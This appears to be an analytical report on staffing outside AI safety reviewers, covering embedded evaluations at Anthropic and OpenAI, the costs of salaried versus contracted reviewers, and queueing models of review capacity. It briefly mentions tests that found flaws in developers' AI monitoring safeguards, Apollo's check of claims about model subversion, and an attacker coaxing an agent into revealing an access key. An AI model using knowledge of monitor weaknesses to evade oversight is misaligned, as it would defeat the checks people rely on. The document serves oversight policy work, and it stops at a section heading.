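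Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It may also disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo's team. These rights give the public some protection against a report that looks more complete than it is.

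| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Period | Since October 2026 | Four months; announced November 2026 |
| Systems | Internal tools much like those of the risk assessment teams | Material relevant to agreed claims about agreed models |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Independent conclusions; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |
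| Can the team discuss redactions publicly? | Yes | Yes |

#### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access. She objects that only two of the four firms seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She says that talking to employees helps reviewers find their blind spots. Without those conversations, reviewers can only request documents they already suspect exist.

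OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

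The point about standards is only partly convincing, because by November OpenAI could look at METR's proposals and the terms Anthropic had accepted a month earlier. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, had also set out a design in which evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

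OpenAI's agreement with Apollo follows that design in being organised around claims. A narrow scope is a reasonable way to use six people for four months, unless it is too narrow to test the claim. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI took the agreement to cover only part of the training of a single model. Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

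EconoTimes is a small outlet, and its article includes no direct response from OpenAI to Meinke's complaint. If he is right, Apollo might find no sign of subversion and still be unable to say much about OpenAI's other models or the rest of that model's training. Six scarce reviewers would then have spent four months on a result that few people could use.

### Assignments that last a few weeks

An embedded review can take weeks rather than months. The tests of monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI took three weeks each. One METR employee carried out the Anthropic test, and METR published the results on 26 March 2026. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research carried out the OpenAI test, and METR published those results on 22 October.

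The work at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations. In November, Apollo got the right to discuss redactions, so OpenAI's terms have improved on this point.

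The exercise also illustrates a drawback of short assignments. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published. If the original reviewers are too busy to return and check the fixes, a newcomer must first learn how the system works. An organiser could avoid much of this waste by booking the original reviewers for a few more days a month or two after they finish.

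Two METR employees and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face attack, another short job. METR had to staff both this investigation and the exercise at OpenAI in the same summer. On 28 July, METR also published an outline of the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such incidents should answer, the access it might need, and how investigators should share their findings. The outline can save time in the next incident because investigators won't have to negotiate every term from scratch.

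This is the only METR job described here that is publicly known to have used both employees and a contractor. Salaried employees worked on the two monitoring exercises, which lasted only three weeks each. A firm can therefore staff a short assignment without contractors if it has enough other work to fill the rest of its employees' year.

### Public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the clearest example of a public body with its own salaried reviewers. Its researchers work in teams on particular risks, such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological misuse, and can develop methods and reuse them on successive models. However, the institute does not always get the access it needs, and for this reason it could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

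The institute has also bought in expertise. In 2024, Apollo Research reported that the institute had contracted it to develop evaluations for deception. Because the contract was with Apollo, its researchers stayed on Apollo's staff. A public body can use this arrangement to get specialists for a limited time without asking them to leave secure jobs.

The US institute tried to outsource more of the testing. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a February 2025 agreement between Scale, a private AI company, and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The two would develop tests together, and AI developers could then have Scale run them and choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and slow. Scale sells testing,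 so this is partly a sales pitch. A government that relies on an outside firm for testing also needs some employees who can judge whether the firm does it well.

#### The EU's scientific panel

Under its AI Act, the European Union has a standing scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission pays them by the task rather than employing them as permanent staff.

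The Commission selects members for their current scientific or technical expertise and their independence from AI providers, and must aim for a fair balance of gender and geography. Members may not take instructions from anyone in their work. Each must also publicly declare their interests, which lets outsiders look for conflicts the Commission has missed. The independence rule excludes a developer's current employees, who are among the people most familiar with frontier models.

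Panel members can alert the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. It could call on a toxicologist for one case and a security researcher for the next without employing either all year.

If each of the 60 people on the list worked ten days a year for the panel, they would supply 600 days, or about 30 reviewer-months at 20 working days a month. METR's six people at Anthropic would supply about 60 reviewer-months if they worked full-time for ten months of the year. The ten days are an assumption, but with so little time from each member, such a panel suits a wide range of brief questions better than a long investigation inside one company.

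Public bodies also have to decide who is qualified to evaluate models. The AI Office held a workshop on this, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report on evaluators' qualifications and independence. An agreed standard would help settle when a company can use the EU code's exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

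### Who employs the reviewers

In the table below, "mixed" means either a team of employees and contractors or a public body that brings in an outside firm. "Probably" means the firm is known but the individual reviewers' employment terms are not.

| Case | People | Length or date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Since October 2026 | Salaried |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | Salaried |
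| METR at OpenAI | Unknown | Announced November 2026 | Probably salaried |
| Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | Announced November 2026 | Probably salaried |
| Test of Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | Three weeks | Salaried |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | Three weeks | Salaried |
| Hugging Face investigation | 3 | At most about six weeks | Mixed |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Unknown | February to March 2026 | Probably salaried |
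| SecureBio's review for Anthropic | Unknown | August 2026 risk report | Probably salaried |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several teams | Permanent | Mixed |
| US institute with Scale AI | Unknown | Agreed February 2025 | Mixed |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | Two-year terms | Contracted |

Only the EU panel relies mainly on individuals paid by the task. Elsewhere, contracts for a single job are common but usually between organisations. A firm accepts a job lasting weeks or months and sends employees who stay on salary after it ends.

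Secrecy may be one reason developers use firms rather than individual experts. A developer that shares its code wants binding agreements, secure computers and somebody to hold responsible for a leak, and a firm can offer these more easily than a freelancer can. Individual experts may also have no obvious way to take part, since Anthropic and OpenAI have been signing agreements with organisations.

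Developers often turn to the same firm, METR, which supplied people for six of the 12 cases in the table. Two of those jobs, inside Anthropic and OpenAI, now overlap. The table may understate the use of contractors, because a firm can hire a virologist for two days without announcing it. It also doesn't show whether salaried reviewers do better work.

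## When does a salaried reviewer cost less than a contracted one?

A salaried reviewer costs less than a contracted one if reviews fill enough of the year. The threshold depends on what an institution pays for each of an employee's working days and for each day of useful work from a contractor. Evaluation firms publish salaries in job adverts, but contractors' rates are much harder to find, so the calculation below starts with invented round numbers and then compares them with real ones.

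### The break-even point

Suppose a salaried reviewer costs $400,000 a year and works 200 days, which comes to $2,000 per working day. A contracted reviewer of the same ability charges $4,000 a day, but the institution pays only for the days it uses.

The employee costs $400,000 whether they spend 20 days or 200 on reviews. A contractor at $4,000 a day costs the same for 100 days of reviews, so the employee costs less once they spend more than 100 days on reviews, which is 50% utilisation.

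| Days of reviewing in the year | Salaried reviewer, total | Contracted reviewer, total | Salaried cost per day of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| 100 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| 150 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $2,667 |
| 200 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $2,000 |

The break-even utilisation is the salaried day cost divided by the contracted day cost. If both prices double, it stays at 50%.

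This calculation assumes an employee's days between reviews are worth nothing, which is usually too pessimistic. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, an August 2026 advert for AI incident investigators, says hires will spend up to several weeks at a time inside a developer, and between investigations will practise, build tools, write up results and help METR recruit. If that other work is worth $1,500 a day to METR, a day without an investigation wastes only $500 of the $2,000. The break-even point then falls to 20% utilisation, or 40 days a year.

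That lower figure applies only if the institution has enough other work for the reviewer. METR seems to, since its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* says many of METR's plans depend on running far more evaluations than it has before. A small institute that employs a virologist for one kind of test may have much less for them to do.

### How many people to hire when demand is uncertain

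Organisers rarely know a year ahead how many reviewers they will need, partly because the results of early tests can determine whether later ones need experts. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing, in which worrying results at one tier trigger the next. The automated tests in the first tier take a few days, while the third tier can take several weeks and include experts who try to get dangerous help from the model.

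An institution can still decide how many reviewers to employ by considering one post at a time. The third salaried reviewer, for example, costs $2,000 every working day, but saves $4,000 on each day when the institution needs at least three reviewers, because it would otherwise pay a contractor. The nth salaried reviewer is worth hiring if the chance of needing at least n reviewers on a given day exceeds the salaried day cost divided by the contracted day cost. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

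With the prices above, the chance must exceed 50%:

| Salaried reviewer | Chance of needing at least this many | Average daily saving on contractors | Daily cost | Hire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | $4,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Second | 90% | $3,600 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Third | 70% | $2,800 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Fourth | 45% | $1,800 | $2,000 | No |
| Fifth | 20% | $800 | $2,000 | No |

The institution hires three people and uses contractors when it needs more. If it never needs more than five reviewers, its average bill is $8,600 a day. The bill would be $8,800 with four employees, about 2% more, and $9,400 with two, so hiring one person too many costs less than hiring one too few.

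An institution can use its own records to estimate the chance that each reviewer will be needed on a given day. If at least three reviewers were busy on 140 of last year's 200 working days, the chance for the third reviewer is 70%. Publication dates are a poor substitute because reviewers may be busy during periods when nothing is published. METR's *Updates* page lists no finished review or evaluation between 26 June and 22 September 2026, but its staff spent part of that summer testing OpenAI's monitoring and investigating the Hugging Face attack.

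An organiser should also apply the rule separately to each specialism. An institution that needs three engineers on most days and a virologist on 30 days a year should employ the engineers and contract the virologist, since 30 days is only 15% of the working year.

### Why short contracts are expensive

Before contractors can review a model, they often have to learn the institution's confidentiality rules, get access to its systems and read about the model. Suppose a contract for 30 days of reviewing also requires 15 paid days of preparation. At $4,000 a day, the institution pays $180,000 for the 45 days, so each day of reviewing costs $6,000.

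The threshold falls to 2,000 ÷ 6,000, or 33%. The fourth reviewer, whom the institution needs on 45% of days, is now worth hiring, but the fifth still isn't.

Preparation matters most on short contracts:

| Useful days in the contract | Paid days | Cost per useful day | Threshold for hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | $8,000 | 25% |
| 30 | 45 | $6,000 | 33% |
| 60 | 75 | $5,000 | 40% |
| 120 | 135 | $4,500 | 44% |

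Employees need time to prepare too, especially the first time they review a developer. The 15 days should therefore include only the extra time a contractor needs. A contractor who returns for a second job needs less extra time if the developer's systems have not changed much.

Some contractors need hardly any preparation. METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted, names the contractor as Ryan Greenblatt, then a Redwood Research employee. He and two METR employees worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. If a contractor needed 15 days of preparation for six useful days, each useful day would cost $14,000 at the illustrative rate. METR presumably avoided most of that preparation by choosing somebody who already studied how AI models misbehave.

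### What reviewers cost in practice

The invented salary of $400,000 is realistic for METR. In March 2026, METR (2026) advertised base pay of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff, and more for exceptional researchers. Its August advert offered incident investigators $402,048 to $578,583.

METR's advertised pay has risen, mostly at the bottom of the range. In 2024, METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. By December 2025, its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* gave a range of $250,000 to $450,000. The bottom of the range rose by about 39% and the top by about 7%, though the jobs may differ somewhat.

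Employees also cost more than their salaries. METR pays for health insurance and, according to its *Careers* page, matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. We assume that benefits and payroll taxes add 20% to salary. According to METR's 2024 advert *Technical Recruiter*, most staff take four to six weeks off a year. That leaves about 220 working days after public holidays and illness. An employee with a $400,000 salary then costs about $2,200 per working day, close to the illustrative $2,000.

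Britain's AI Security Institute pays far less. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert with a deadline of 30 September 2026, lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for people who try to break models' safeguards. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but this excludes the "technical allowance" that makes up a large part of each salary. The pension adds about £21,600 at the best-paid level.

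Developers' pay limits how cheaply an evaluator can hire. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top developers. If so, developers pay similar amounts, not counting shares. A public institute with a top salary of £145,000 cannot match the pay or the shares.

#### Contractors' rates

Published rates for contracted experts are surprisingly low. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, listed $60 to $70 an hour for biology PhDs in January 2026. OpenTrain's listing *AI evaluation benchmark researcher* offers $60 to $90 an hour for about 35 hours a week. In early 2025, METR's listing *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour for the people who successfully completed tasks fastest.

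| | Form | Approximate cost per working day |
|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | Salaried | $1,560–$2,740 |
| METR, incident investigators | Salaried | $2,190–$3,160 |
| UK AISI, misuse red team | Salaried | £350–£760, before payroll taxes |
| Mercor, biology PhDs | Contracted | $480–$560 |
| OpenTrain, benchmark researchers | Contracted | $480–$720 |
| METR, software engineers | Contracted | $800–$2,000 |

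The contracted rates assume an eight-hour day and leave out any fee that Mercor or OpenTrain charges its clients. On these figures, contractors would almost always be cheaper, but they do different work from reviewers who must decide whether a developer's safety case is sound. METR's contractors completed programming tasks so that METR could compare models with people. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* describes a one-off study in which 25 experts each complete one task and then rank five attempts by AI models.

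The rates are still useful for narrow questions. Suppose a review needs a biologist to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. If the question involves no secrets and little preparation, an institution can probably buy that judgement for much less than an employee costs per day. It should then contract a biologist, however often it needs one.

No evaluation firm or consultancy appears to publish a day rate for a fully qualified reviewer, but one can estimate it from what the reviewer could earn as an employee. A reviewer who could earn $2,000 a day in a job, and expects to find clients for only half of their working days, has to charge $4,000 a day to earn as much. If they expect to be busy 80% of the time, they need to charge only $2,500. A professor with a university salary might accept less, while a firm that supplies the reviewer will add its own overheads.

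The organiser needs only a rough estimate of this price. With the probabilities in the example, the organiser following the rule hires three employees if a contractor costs about $2,900 to $4,400 per useful day, and four if a contractor costs between $4,400 and $10,000.

The ratio could be very different at a public institute. If a contractor charged the UK institute £2,000 a day, its best-paid employee would cost less than the contractor at any utilisation above 38%. Low public salaries are therefore a reason to employ reviewers rather than contract them, as long as suitable people accept the jobs.

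### Costs that a day rate leaves out

Vetting a reviewer costs about the same for a month's work as for a career. METR checks candidates' backgrounds and references, and its *Careers* page describes paid work tests and an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. The UK institute requires a criminal record check and basic security clearance before it appoints anyone, and strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check. Some other public-sector posts require more. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, required eligibility for Developed Vetting, one of the highest British clearances, for a two-year post paying £45,505 to £51,465.

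Organisers can avoid some of this by requiring only the clearance each job needs. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the work on biological evaluations needs no clearance, such as testing how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods.

New people also need training in keeping secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes one-to-one sessions in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. Staff also learn how information can leak in less obvious ways, such as by confirming that METR does not have access to a particular model. They refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and only those working on an evaluation can see the model's answers.

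#### Secure equipment

One of METR's two security incidents in 2026 shows why reviewers should not use their own computers. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR access key. A flaw in the researcher's app disabled its login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for the key, then used it for three weeks. METR (2026) estimates the stolen usage would have been worth about $600,000, although the developer had provided it free.

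METR afterwards clarified its rules for employees and contractors on keeping METR data or credentials on outside devices. Without those rules, a contractor who uses their own laptop and cloud account would create the same risk. METR already restricts most of its services to approved devices, so somebody has to set one up for each new person and remove their access when they leave.

When attackers probed METR's public systems in the second incident, METR temporarily turned off nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data. Reviewers who needed that data could not have done their normal work, and a contractor might have charged for the wait.

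Other security costs don't depend on how a reviewer is employed. METR advertises a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* role at $328,000 to $579,000 and a *Chief information security officer* role to lead a new security team. METR needs these people even if it never hires a contractor, so their pay shouldn't count as a cost of contracting. But a consultancy will include a share of its own security team's pay in its day rate.

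#### Legal work and supervision

Each contract also needs terms on secrecy, conflicts of interest, publication and liability for leaks. An employee agrees to most of these only once. The developer may also want to approve each contractor and their terms.

When a reviewer is contracted, a permanent member of staff has to brief them and check their work. Thurnherr and colleagues count coordination as a cost when a government institute develops evaluations with outside experts, but think the institute can oversee such work more easily than work it funds through a grant.

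These costs might add up as follows for 30 days of reviewing. The last two amounts are guesses:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 30 days of reviewing | $120,000 |
| 15 days of preparation | $60,000 |
| Six days of supervision by an employee | $12,000 |
| Vetting, a secure computer and legal work | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$204,000** |

Each useful day now costs $6,800, and the threshold falls from 33% to 29%. Under the rule, the organiser still hires four people. Preparation is by far the largest hidden cost here, so an organiser who wants cheaper contracts should reduce it first, for example by giving contractors a good written guide to the developer's systems.

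### Who pays to train a reviewer who then leaves?

Employees also cost more than the simple calculation suggests if they leave early. Suppose a new reviewer spends their first 50 working days learning the job, and the institution pays $21,000 to recruit them, the amount METR offered in December 2025 to anybody who referred a successful candidate. The cost of each productive working day depends on how long they stay:

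| Length of stay | Total cost | Productive days | Cost per productive day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $421,000 | 150 | $2,807 |
| Two years | $821,000 | 350 | $2,346 |
| Four years | $1,621,000 | 750 | $2,161 |

If a contractor costs $6,000 per useful day, a salaried reviewer who stays one year costs less only if needed on more than 47% of days. For one who stays two years, the threshold is 39%. The institution needs a fourth reviewer on 45% of days, so that post is worth filling only if the person stays longer than a year. The UK institute seems aware of this problem. In its advert for a *Cyber Security researcher*, it asks applicants to be available for at least 24 months and four days a week, though an employer can seldom stop somebody from leaving after 12 months.

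Labour economists distinguish general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful to only one. An employer has good reason to pay for specific training, since no other employer will offer the worker more for having it. If an employer pays for general training, a competitor can hire the worker away afterwards by offering higher pay. In theory, workers therefore pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

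Most of what a reviewer learns is useful to other employers. The ability to recognise a misleading evaluation is valuable to METR, Apollo and the UK institute, and also to OpenAI, although knowledge of METR's own software is less valuable elsewhere. New reviewers don't appear to pay for this training by accepting low wages, since even the bottom of METR's advertised range is above $285,000. METR, and therefore its donors, probably pays for much of it.

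An evaluator that expects to lose its trainees will train fewer people and try to hire experienced reviewers from other evaluators. If every evaluator does this, too few people learn the job. A government or a pooled fund has less reason to care which evaluator a trainee joins. If someone trained at METR moves to the UK institute, METR loses its investment, but the pool of reviewers stays the same size. The pool shrinks if that person joins a developer instead.

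Contracts don't solve the problem, because contractors take their training with them when the job ends. The institution can recover some of that training's value by hiring the contractor again or offering a permanent post. METR offered permanent posts to some of its infrastructure contractors. Greenblatt was on METR's technical staff by November 2026, so METR may have gained an employee whose work it already knew, while Redwood, his employer until then, would have lost one.

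### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The staffing rule assumes that a contractor is always available at the usual price. Mercor tries to make this true for machine-learning experts. It says in *ML Engineer (Coding Agent Experience)* that it keeps a permanent list of them because new projects start at short notice. But this is Mercor's description of its own service, and being on the list doesn't give an expert security clearance or a developer's trust. SecureBio had four business days to evaluate Astra, so a contractor who needed 15 days to prepare could not have helped.

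Contractors are also hardest to find when institutions need them most. After a major incident, several evaluators and the developer may look for the same few specialists in the same week. The average day rate over a year then understates what a contractor costs in an emergency, if one is available at all.

A late review can cost far more than either kind of reviewer. In the example, the institution needs a fifth reviewer on 20% of days. It might find a contractor, at $6,000 a day, on only half of those days, and lose $20,000 a day to delay on the other half. A fifth employee would then save an average of $13,000 per day of need, or $2,600 per working day. That exceeds the $2,000 daily salary cost, so the institution should hire the fifth employee after all. With the other figures unchanged, this holds whenever a day's delay costs more than $14,000.

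When no reviewer is available, the developer may have to postpone a release, or it may release the model without the review and leave the public with the risk. Most of this harm falls on others, so an evaluation firm that considers only its own budget will employ too few reviewers. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that if harm could come soon and no adequate evaluation exists, whoever can develop one fastest should do so. The same reasoning applies to an urgent review, even if the fastest reviewer is the most expensive.

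The rule also assumes that an organization with enough money can hire more reviewers. METR already has more money than it can spend on suitable people, so even if the calculation favors hiring four reviewers, METR may not be able to fill the positions.

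## How many reviews can a small pool complete, and what suffers when it is overloaded?

Four teams that each need six weeks for a review can complete at most about 35 reviews a year. An organiser should plan for fewer, because requests arrive irregularly and teams with no spare time soon build up a long queue. When developers refuse to wait, reviewers have to cut reviews short or turn some down. Patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time for each, and overloaded reviewers of AI models may well do the same.

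### How long a request waits

Queueing theory has a standard model for estimating the wait when several teams share one queue. Its inputs are how many requests arrive each week, how many weeks a review takes, and how many teams there are. The model assumes that requests arrive independently and that the next free team takes the request that has waited longest.

If a request arrives every two weeks on average and a review takes six weeks on average, there is enough work to keep three teams busy all the time (0.5 requests per week × 6 weeks = 3). Three teams would still be too few, because they could never make up the time they lost when requests happened to be scarce. The queue would tend to grow without limit.

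With more than three teams, the Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new request finds every team busy. Its author, the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, developed it for telephone exchanges. If *a* is the amount of work (here 3) and *c* is the number of teams, the steps are:

- X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)
- Y = 1 + a + a²÷2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹÷(c − 1)!
- chance of having to wait = X ÷ (X + Y)
- mean wait = chance of having to wait × length of a review ÷ (c − a)

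For four teams, X is 13.5 and Y is 13, so the chance of having to wait is 13.5 ÷ 26.5, or 51%. The mean wait is 0.51 × 6 ÷ 1, or about 3.1 weeks, including requests that a team can start at once. Requests that have to wait are delayed six weeks on average.

If the organiser splits the four teams into two pairs, each serving half of the developers, each pair receives one request every four weeks. Every team is as busy as before, but the mean wait rises to 7.7 weeks. Keeping the teams shared and adding a fifth would instead cut the mean wait to 0.7 weeks.

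| Arrangement | Utilisation | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 75% | 64% | 7.7 weeks | 46% |
| Four shared teams | 75% | 51% | 3.1 weeks | 26% |
| Five shared teams | 60% | 24% | 0.7 weeks | 6% |

### Shared or dedicated teams?

Sharing teams shortens the wait because a team in one pair no longer sits idle while requests queue for the other. Sharing can save more time than hiring more teams. Six teams in two separate groups of three would have a mean wait of 0.9 weeks, longer than the wait for five shared teams.

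However, a dedicated team does not have to relearn how its developer's monitoring works or whom to ask for a missing document. If this familiarity cuts the average review from six weeks to five, two separate pairs of teams have a mean wait of 3.2 weeks, almost the same as four shared teams that take six weeks per review. A developer would then get its finished review about a week sooner from its dedicated pair.

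An organiser can get some of both benefits by giving each team a developer it normally reviews, but letting the team take other requests when it is free. This works best if the teams keep notes in a common format and have permission to work for more than one developer.

### Why reviewers need spare time

Keeping salaried reviewers busy lowers the cost of each review, but the wait grows very quickly as four shared teams approach full utilisation:

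| Requests a year | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 50% | 0.5 weeks |
| 26 | 75% | 3.1 weeks |
| 31 | 90% | 11.8 weeks |
| 33 | 95% | 26.7 weeks |

Going from 31 to 33 requests a year adds about 15 weeks to the mean wait. These are long-run averages, and at such high utilisation a pool that starts without a backlog would take years to reach them. The table is still a good reason not to plan for a pool that is always full.

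Holidays can push a pool towards overload. If each team works only ten months of the year, we can treat an average review as taking 7.2 weeks of calendar time instead of six. With 26 requests a year, utilisation then rises from 75% to 90%, and the mean wait rises from 3.1 weeks to about 14.

Reviewers can do other work between reviews, provided they can drop it when a request arrives. A reviewer who has promised to finish a paper by Friday is no more available than one in the middle of a review.

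### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that review lengths vary widely around their average. Real reviews do vary, from three weeks for tests of monitoring systems to four months for Apollo's assessment at OpenAI. If four-fifths of reviews took three weeks and the rest took 18, the average would be six weeks and the variation would match the model's. If every review took exactly six weeks, the mean wait with four shared teams would be only about a week and a half.

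Its assumption about arrivals is too optimistic, because developers often release models close together, partly because they compete. If the 26 requests a year arrived two at a time, with a pair every four weeks on average, the amount of work would be the same, but the mean wait for four shared teams would rise from 3.1 weeks to 5.4.

METR's publication record is also uneven. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on model evaluations for 2025. METR published six between 31 January and 16 April and three in the rest of the year. Three of the nine covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, without the companies' involvement. METR had more freedom over when to do those three, so it could fit them around work with a fixed date. But publication dates only roughly show when staff were busy.

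The list has only two such reports for 2026, but that year METR also reviewed several developers' risk reports and placed staff inside Anthropic. The number of reports of one kind can therefore fall while the total amount of reviewing rises.

#### When one team cannot replace another

The model also treats every team as able to do every job. If a fifth of requests concerned biology, and one of the four teams handled all of these and nothing else, biology requests would wait an average of nine weeks. Other requests would wait an average of 6.5 weeks, because the remaining three teams could no longer call on the fourth at busy times.

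Training a second team to handle simple biology reviews would help even if the team could not handle the hardest ones. The biology specialists could also answer short questions for other teams instead of taking over whole reviews.

Confidentiality has a similar effect. If one of the four teams goes to work inside a developer behind an information barrier, as METR's team at Anthropic does, only three remain for the other requests. Twenty-six requests a year would fully occupy those three, leaving no spare capacity for a busy month. The organiser has to reduce the number of requests or replace the team before it leaves.

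### Do contractors add capacity in a rush?

A contractor adds capacity in a rush only if no one else is already relying on them. Several firms may each have the same expert on their call list, so every list looks adequate even though the firms together have counted one person several times.

Suppose three evaluation firms each need an extra reviewer in 20% of weeks, and they share a list of two contractors. If their busy weeks are unrelated, all three will need a contractor at once in 0.8% of weeks, or about once every two and a half years. If the same model releases make all three busy at once, one firm will go without a contractor in 20% of weeks, or about ten weeks a year.

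Developers and evaluation firms may compete for the same reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can use outside assessors to increase capacity during intensive testing. That testing is likely to come just before a major release, when evaluation firms are also looking for help.

Some contractors also come from other organisations in the pool. Redwood Research, for example, had to do without Ryan Greenblatt while he helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Moving him made sense if the investigation was more urgent than his other work, but it did not increase the number of people who could do such work.

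A professor who normally teaches, or a retired security researcher, adds more reviewing capacity because they would not otherwise be reviewing. An institution could pay such people to keep certain weeks free, whether or not it ends up needing them. It would lose part of the saving that makes contractors attractive, but would know that somebody was available.

### How long reviewers get before a release

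A developer with a launch date may not wait for a free team. If a firm turned away every request it could not start at once, four shared teams in the example would lose 21% of requests, or about five a year. Splitting the four teams into two separate pairs would raise the loss to 31%, while sharing five teams would reduce it to 11%.

METR regularly measures how long a task AI models can complete, but it already misses some models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model some time after release, or skip it, because of limited capacity. A late result is still useful for measuring a long-term trend, but it may come too late for a decision about whether to release a model.

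*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators get no access before a model's release, while others get from less than a week to more than 20 business days. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week or less for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

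Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They have time to try well-known ways around a model's safeguards and run public benchmarks, but usually not to design new tests, adapt old ones, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A failed test may then leave a gap in the results, or the evaluators may mistake a fault in their own software for a limit on the model's abilities.

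A longer period has drawbacks too. The developer has to supervise the evaluators for longer and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much in those 20 days that the evaluators' results no longer apply to the version the public receives.

Even with four weeks of access, reviewers may assess only part of the risk. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the model's August 2025 release and examined whether it could carry out any of METR's three main threat scenarios. METR did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse.

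#### More days on the calendar or more days of work?

Charnock and colleagues assume that the same number of people work throughout the evaluation, so a longer evaluation takes more expert hours. If so, a pool that does better reviews can complete fewer of them. Four teams could in theory complete 208 one-week reviews a year, but only 52 four-week reviews.

A longer review period can also help when the amount of work stays the same. If a review needs five days of work and the developer allows 20, the organiser has 15 days to find a free team. Developers could therefore relieve some pressure on reviewers just by giving access earlier.

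A six-week review does not fit into 20 business days, even with no queue, so a developer that wants one must involve the reviewers while it is still training the model.

Hiring more reviewers would not make developers give earlier access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short because companies give access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

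Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a lack of time. Evaluators who see only the model's answers have to ask a question many times to estimate how often it answers correctly. They need fewer attempts if they can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Many developers are reluctant to share these probabilities because an outsider could use them to work out details of the model's design.

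### What reviewers miss when they have too little time

A firm with a long queue has a strong incentive to shorten its reviews. If four shared teams cut the average review from six weeks to five, the mean wait falls from 3.1 weeks to 1.1. Developers see the shorter wait at once, but the checks that reviewers drop to save time may go unnoticed.

#### Patent examiners

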